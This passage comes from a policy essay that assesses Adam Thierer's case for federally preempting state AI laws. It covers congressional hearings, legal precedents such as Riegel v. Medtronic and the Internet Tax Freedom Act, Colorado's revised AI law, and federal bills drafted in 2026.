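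Some start-ups opposed a moratorium altogether, including Bria AI, which sells image generators trained on licensed pictures. Bria may gain from rules that would be expensive for less careful competitors, so its position could be as self-interested as the founders' letter. These statements can't show what most start-ups want, but they suggest that many of the founders on Thierer's side wanted one set of rules rather than none. The House bill offered no national standards to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

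### Thierer's ties to industry

Thierer has disclosed one formal connection to a business lobby. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) told the Joint Economic Committee that he had recently served on the Chamber of Commerce's AI commission. A year later, he and the Chamber's Heather testified on the same side. Serving on the commission gave Thierer a working relationship with the Chamber, but he has opposed advance approval since at least *Permissionless Innovation*.

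In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer cited Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and stands to profit if regulation costs them less. Citing them is not evidence of payment, and scholars should cite people who know an industry well. But it matters that much of the evidence for the Little Tech argument comes from investors, trade groups and advocates with a stake in the outcome. Independent estimates of what state AI laws cost would be more useful than another letter from either side.

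Trahan came closest to raising the question of influence in front of Thierer. She said at the May hearing that the technology industry had been "wildly successful in shaping the discourse around regulation" in Congress, and that the word "regulation" seemed to frighten many of her colleagues and "at least one of our witnesses". She did not name the witness or accuse anyone of taking money, and no member asked Thierer about R Street's donors. A news story about the hearing, which R Street reposted, had the headline *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. "Pro-industry" fairly describes the position Thierer took there, but it is not an allegation that anyone paid him to take it.

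R Street is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and a company can influence a policy debate by donating to a think tank whose scholars already agree with it. The money doesn't change the scholars' minds, but it lets them hire more staff and publish more than equally sincere people whose views attract fewer donors. Thierer's long consistency is good evidence that he believes what he writes, but it doesn't show whether industry money has helped his views reach Congress.

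### Two tests in June 2026

Two disputes in June 2026 offer better evidence about Thierer's independence, because in each he criticized people who might have been his allies. According to press reports, the White House was considering a deal in which major technology firms would support several online safety bills in exchange for some preemption of state AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow urged the companies, the public and policymakers to reject the deal.

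Withrow and Thierer expected the bills to include the Kids Online Safety Act, which they said would force platforms to remove anything that might promote harms as vague as "anxiety". Another likely bill would make app stores verify the age of every mobile device user. They considered such requirements unconstitutional. They also feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would add federal AI rules while leaving existing state ones in place.

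Thierer was thus willing to turn down a deal that might have delivered part of his main goal, even if large companies wanted it. That counts against the idea that he simply follows their lead. But the bills would have imposed new duties on technology companies, and he thought the preemption on offer was too weak. Someone who wanted only to minimize regulation of the industry could have rejected the deal too.

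The other dispute began on June 12. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security and used its power over exports. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

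Anthropic has been more favorable to AI regulation than many of its competitors, and some people on social media were delighted by its trouble. Thierer disputes the company's regulatory strategy but did not share their delight. With Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, he argued that the order was "nothing to celebrate". Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, warned that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would make companies slow to release new models. They pointed out that every AI model, like all earlier software, will have flaws to patch, so the government could use the same reasoning against any laboratory. They even thought it plausible that the episode would advance Anthropic's strategy.

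Thierer also criticized the administration in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He says that its first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", and he objects to officials forcing "politically unfavored actors" to pull their models from the market. He was defending a company he disagreed with against an administration that shared his dislike of state AI laws. This is good evidence that he applies his principle whichever company or party benefits.

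It is weaker evidence that he is independent of the industry as a whole, since he was still defending a large AI developer against government intervention. A harder test would be his position on a rule that large developers resist and smaller companies need, such as Kak's proposal that developers tell the businesses using their models more about how the models were built. Nobody at the May 2025 hearing asked Thierer for his view of that proposal.

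## The objection that preemption overrides state experiment

Many of Thierer's critics want state legislatures to have the same freedom to learn by trial and error that he wants for companies. States would lose some of that freedom if Congress preempted their AI laws. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on September 18, 2025, Neil Richards opposed broad preemption, while Thierer and Kevin Frazier defended a leading federal role.

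### States as laboratories

Richards asked the subcommittee to imagine that Congress had, in 2000, barred states from regulating the internet. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, he said the country would then have no broad requirement for website privacy policies, no laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and no comprehensive privacy statutes. States also wrote laws on facial recognition and on employers demanding workers' social media passwords. Richards thought such laws had helped the technology industry by earning customers' trust. Without them, he said, "we would still be afraid to give our credit card numbers to Amazon".

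The Amazon example is a poor one because Amazon had millions of customers before California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and federal law had limited cardholders' fraud losses since the 1970s. But the rest of the list is hard to dismiss, because Congress still hasn't passed a general law on privacy or data breaches. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) adds two more examples. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, and it led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook. A 2024 Tennessee law was the first to protect musicians from unauthorized AI voice clones.

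Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that the advantage of states is "speed and locality". State officials are closer to the people affected, and Congress could later copy whatever works. They find complaints about a patchwork of state laws unconvincing, since makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules. The essay criticizes the case for a moratorium but does not name Thierer.

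Those industries are awkward examples, because federal standards override many state rules in all of them. At the hearing, Thierer used one of them to make the opposite point, saying nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But his example is awkward too, because drug companies got national uniformity together with a strict national regulator. The FDA makes them prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, which is the kind of regulation he least wants for AI.

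Thierer's main reply to the argument that states are laboratories for policy is that some state experiments affect people and companies in other states. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025), he counts almost 50 pending AI measures in California and more than 130 in New York. He argues that if companies everywhere have to meet the strictest large state's standard, no other state can try lighter regulation.

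Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country", and Frazier said people forget that condition. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, he said, but training a second frontier model to satisfy one state would cost a billion dollars. Brandeis was defending an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice. Thierer would surely have opposed that law, but the case fits Frazier's reading because ice was a local business.

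Their argument works best for laws about how companies train models. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, discusses Thierer by name and accepts a narrow moratorium on such laws. But he points out that they are a small minority. Most state AI laws concern how people use the technology. New Hampshire's ban on deepfakes in political campaigns, for example, doesn't bind campaigns in Texas. Lichfield would let states pass as many laws of this kind as they like. He writes that if lawmakers want a learning period, it is hard to think of a better way to learn than 50 experiments at once.

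Thierer complains both that California will set the rules for the whole country and that the states will create a patchwork, and these complaints are in tension. If every developer follows California because its market is too big to lose, the country has a single standard, though it may be too strict. For frontier models, events since the hearing look closer to a single standard than to a patchwork. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days after the hearing, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a frontier model law after reworking it to resemble SB 53. Thierer was right to expect large states to lead, but they did not give developers two wholly different sets of rules.

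### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent

Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked Richards whether Congress had ever overridden state laws while it considered what to do. "I can't think of one", Richards replied. Thierer had already cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 in his opening statement as an example of Congress building a national market. Three months earlier, Frazier and Thierer had used the act to answer the general charge of "preemption without protection", noting that Congress did not replace the state taxes it barred with a new tax or regulatory regime.

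The act barred states and localities from taxing internet access, though those that already did could continue. It also barred them from taxing an online sale more heavily than the same sale in a shop, or taxing it twice, but they could still charge ordinary sales tax. Congress meant the ban to last three years while a commission studied the subject, but extended it repeatedly.

Richards overlooked the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act, which is a precedent for a pause with no federal replacement, but a weak one for the House moratorium. States that can't tax internet access can raise the money some other way, but they may have no substitute for regulating a dangerous product. The 1998 act covered only taxes, so California could still pass its breach notification law while the ban was in force. The act also spared some existing taxes, whereas the House moratorium would have suspended AI laws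 that states had already passed.

The act's history also gives reason to doubt that a moratorium on AI laws would be temporary. The three-year tax ban became permanent, though Congress may have kept it because it worked well. A ten-year pause on state AI laws would give companies even longer to get used to operating without them, and companies would probably lobby to extend it.

Section 230 is a closer match, because it blocked many claims under state law without putting a federal duty in their place. But it took away lawsuits, which Thierer wants to keep.

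### Whether injured people could still sue

Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought that if Congress preempted state AI laws, it would also preempt the negligence claims Thierer's policy relied on as a remedy, unless it explicitly said otherwise. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a catheter that burst inside a patient. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices, and the Court held that this word included common-law duties.

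Thierer told the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, that civil rights, fraud, competition and consumer protection laws would survive either a moratorium or preemption. He added that America had no shortage of trial lawyers and that they should "throw the book at bad actors". He had also listed product defects law and common-law remedies in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* in May 2025.

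The wording of the House moratorium mostly supports Thierer on this point. It applied to any "law or regulation" that regulated AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, a 2002 case about a boat propeller, the Supreme Court ruled that a similar phrase did not cover common-law claims. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it should also have fallen under the moratorium's exception for rules that treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions".

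But a court would have had to decide what counts as comparable to a chatbot that poses as a teenager's girlfriend. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the phrase might lead to litigation. Richards predicted that technology companies would raise preemption as a defense in every case and that courts would spend years working out its limits. Megan Garcia might eventually have won that argument, but she would have had to pay lawyers to make it, and only afterward would a court have considered what had happened to her son.

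The moratorium would have been more likely to block new state laws than old common-law claims. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its civil rights law for "all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, including some based on ordinary statistics, so it might have blocked the law they suggested. In his May statement, Thierer had praised the moratorium for stopping "backdoor AI regulation" through new rules on such systems.

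Congress could settle most of this dispute with a sentence saying that the federal law does not affect common-law claims. Issa, a Republican who favors a national framework, proposed to "carve around" the common law this way. But judges develop the common law slowly, after someone has been hurt, and Richards thought state legislatures should also be able to experiment with statutes.

### The governors' objection and Thierer's plan

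On June 27, 2025, four days before the Senate removed the moratorium, 17 Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress. They praised the rest of the budget bill, but said that stripping states of the power to regulate AI without a thoughtful public debate was "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, supported it at first, then opposed it because she wanted federal protections for children and creators in place first.

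Governors and attorneys general have an interest in keeping their powers. But the governors who opposed the moratorium belonged to the party that proposed it, so partisanship can't explain their opposition.

Thierer, by contrast, says in his testimony that the founders gave Congress power over interstate commerce so that it could remove barriers that states might put up. He cites his June 2025 essay, "The AI Regulatory Moratorium and the Proper Understanding of American Federalism". R Street Institute's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret* makes a similar argument, complaining that state legislators use congressional "inaction" to justify meddling in national issues when "the Constitution has no such exception".

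This argument gives good reason to think Congress may act, but little reason to think states must wait until it does. States don't need permission from Congress to protect their residents. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but they decide case by case. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the California pork law that Frazier mentioned.

Frazier had a better answer to the governors. When California changes how a company trains its models, he said, people in other states end up using AI shaped by legislators they can't vote out. That is also a complaint about democratic consent, and Congress is the obvious place to resolve it because every state is represented there. But in July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed moratorium.

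Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had co-chaired the House AI task force, told Thierer, "I know you were in support of the AI moratorium, your approach failed", and asked what Congress should regulate instead. Thierer suggested that Congress borrow ideas from the states. He also cited the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexual images without consent, including deepfakes, as proof that Congress could still pass targeted rules. He did not defend the moratorium, but said the country needed "some preemption", with certain powers reserved to the states.

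Under Thierer's written plan, only the federal government would regulate frontier models or set advance rules on discrimination, such as mandatory audits. He argues that state rules for frontier models harm the country more than they benefit any one state, and that state officials lack access to classified intelligence about the risks. He also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might investigate state AI laws that harm competition.

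States would keep their generally applicable laws and could focus on AI in policing, schools and elections. They could also set up "sandboxes", where companies test products under relaxed rules. This preemption would be much narrower than the moratorium Thierer defended in May, which Lichfield read as blocking nearly all state laws on the use of AI.

The plan depends on separating rules about developing AI from rules about using it, and some laws affect both. Suppose a state requires employers to check whether their hiring software rejects too many older applicants. The employer is only using the software, but if the software fails the check, the developer will probably have to change it. Thierer would treat a mandatory audit like this as a rule about development, though a state could reasonably call it a rule about hiring.

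### Where the two sides came closer

Lieu also asked Richards how a company with one model could comply if one state required no testing of a new language model, another required tests in 27 areas, and a third required tests in 35. Richards admitted that it would be "very challenging". He said that he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal law, which would naturally preempt some state law.

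Earlier he had told Johnson that states should lead particularly on "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI", a distinction close to the one Thierer and Frazier draw. Thierer wrote that Congress could consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. Even Issa agreed that preemption without a solution "would not be well received".

Richards and Thierer still disagreed about whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. Richards told Raskin that Congress can set a national standard and let states adopt stronger ones. Thierer wants the federal standard to be the only one for frontier models. A floor would let states protect people if Congress set weak rules, but it would not solve the problem in Lieu's example, because the third state could still demand its 35 tests. A ceiling would solve that problem, but the whole country would then depend on Congress to get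 the standard right and keep it up to date.

### Colorado and Washington since the moratorium

Republicans in Congress tried to revive the moratorium in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

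Colorado's 2024 law required companies to assess AI systems for discrimination before using them in important decisions, such as hiring or lending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the judge did not rule on the merits. Colorado was already preparing to replace the law.

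Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, after it passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can ask the company to correct their personal data and have a human review the decision. The new law drops the impact assessments and the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the kind of rules Thierer wanted Congress to preempt, and relies instead on the state's existing civil rights law.

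Both sides can cite this history. Thierer had warned that the 2024 law was too complex, and legislators evidently came to agree. His critics can reply that Colorado corrected its own mistake without an act of Congress, although it did so under federal pressure. But the state's experiment produced little evidence because the old law never took effect, so nobody learned whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost.

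In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer protection law might preempt even the new version of Colorado's law. The FTC argues that developers who fear liability could alter their models' outputs in ways that deceive users. Colorado has continued to prepare for the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding delay of at least 12 months, arguing that a promise of leniency is not firm enough for businesses to plan around.

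Members of Congress have moved toward pairing preemption with federal rules. Lori Trahan, who had called the 2025 moratorium a giveaway, worked with Jay Obernolte on a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year, but that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

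Without a federal law, companies will soon face a patchwork. Colorado's law and new California rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds large differences between them. For example, a company with $10 million in annual revenue that handles few people's data and doesn't sell it might use software to rank job applicants, with a manager making the final choice. California's rules would not apply, because the company is too small and a person makes the decision. Colorado's law would apply if the ranking had more than a trivial effect on the manager's choice. The company would need to study both sets of rules to find that out, which is the kind of cost Thierer has in mind.

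Thierer does not expect Congress to help. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (November 4, 2026), he predicts that they will prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House on a comprehensive AI law. He expects states to pass more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin regulating robots. Londono (2026) is more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that Democrats who want strict rules will need a bill that Trump won't veto, which leaves room for a lighter federal law.
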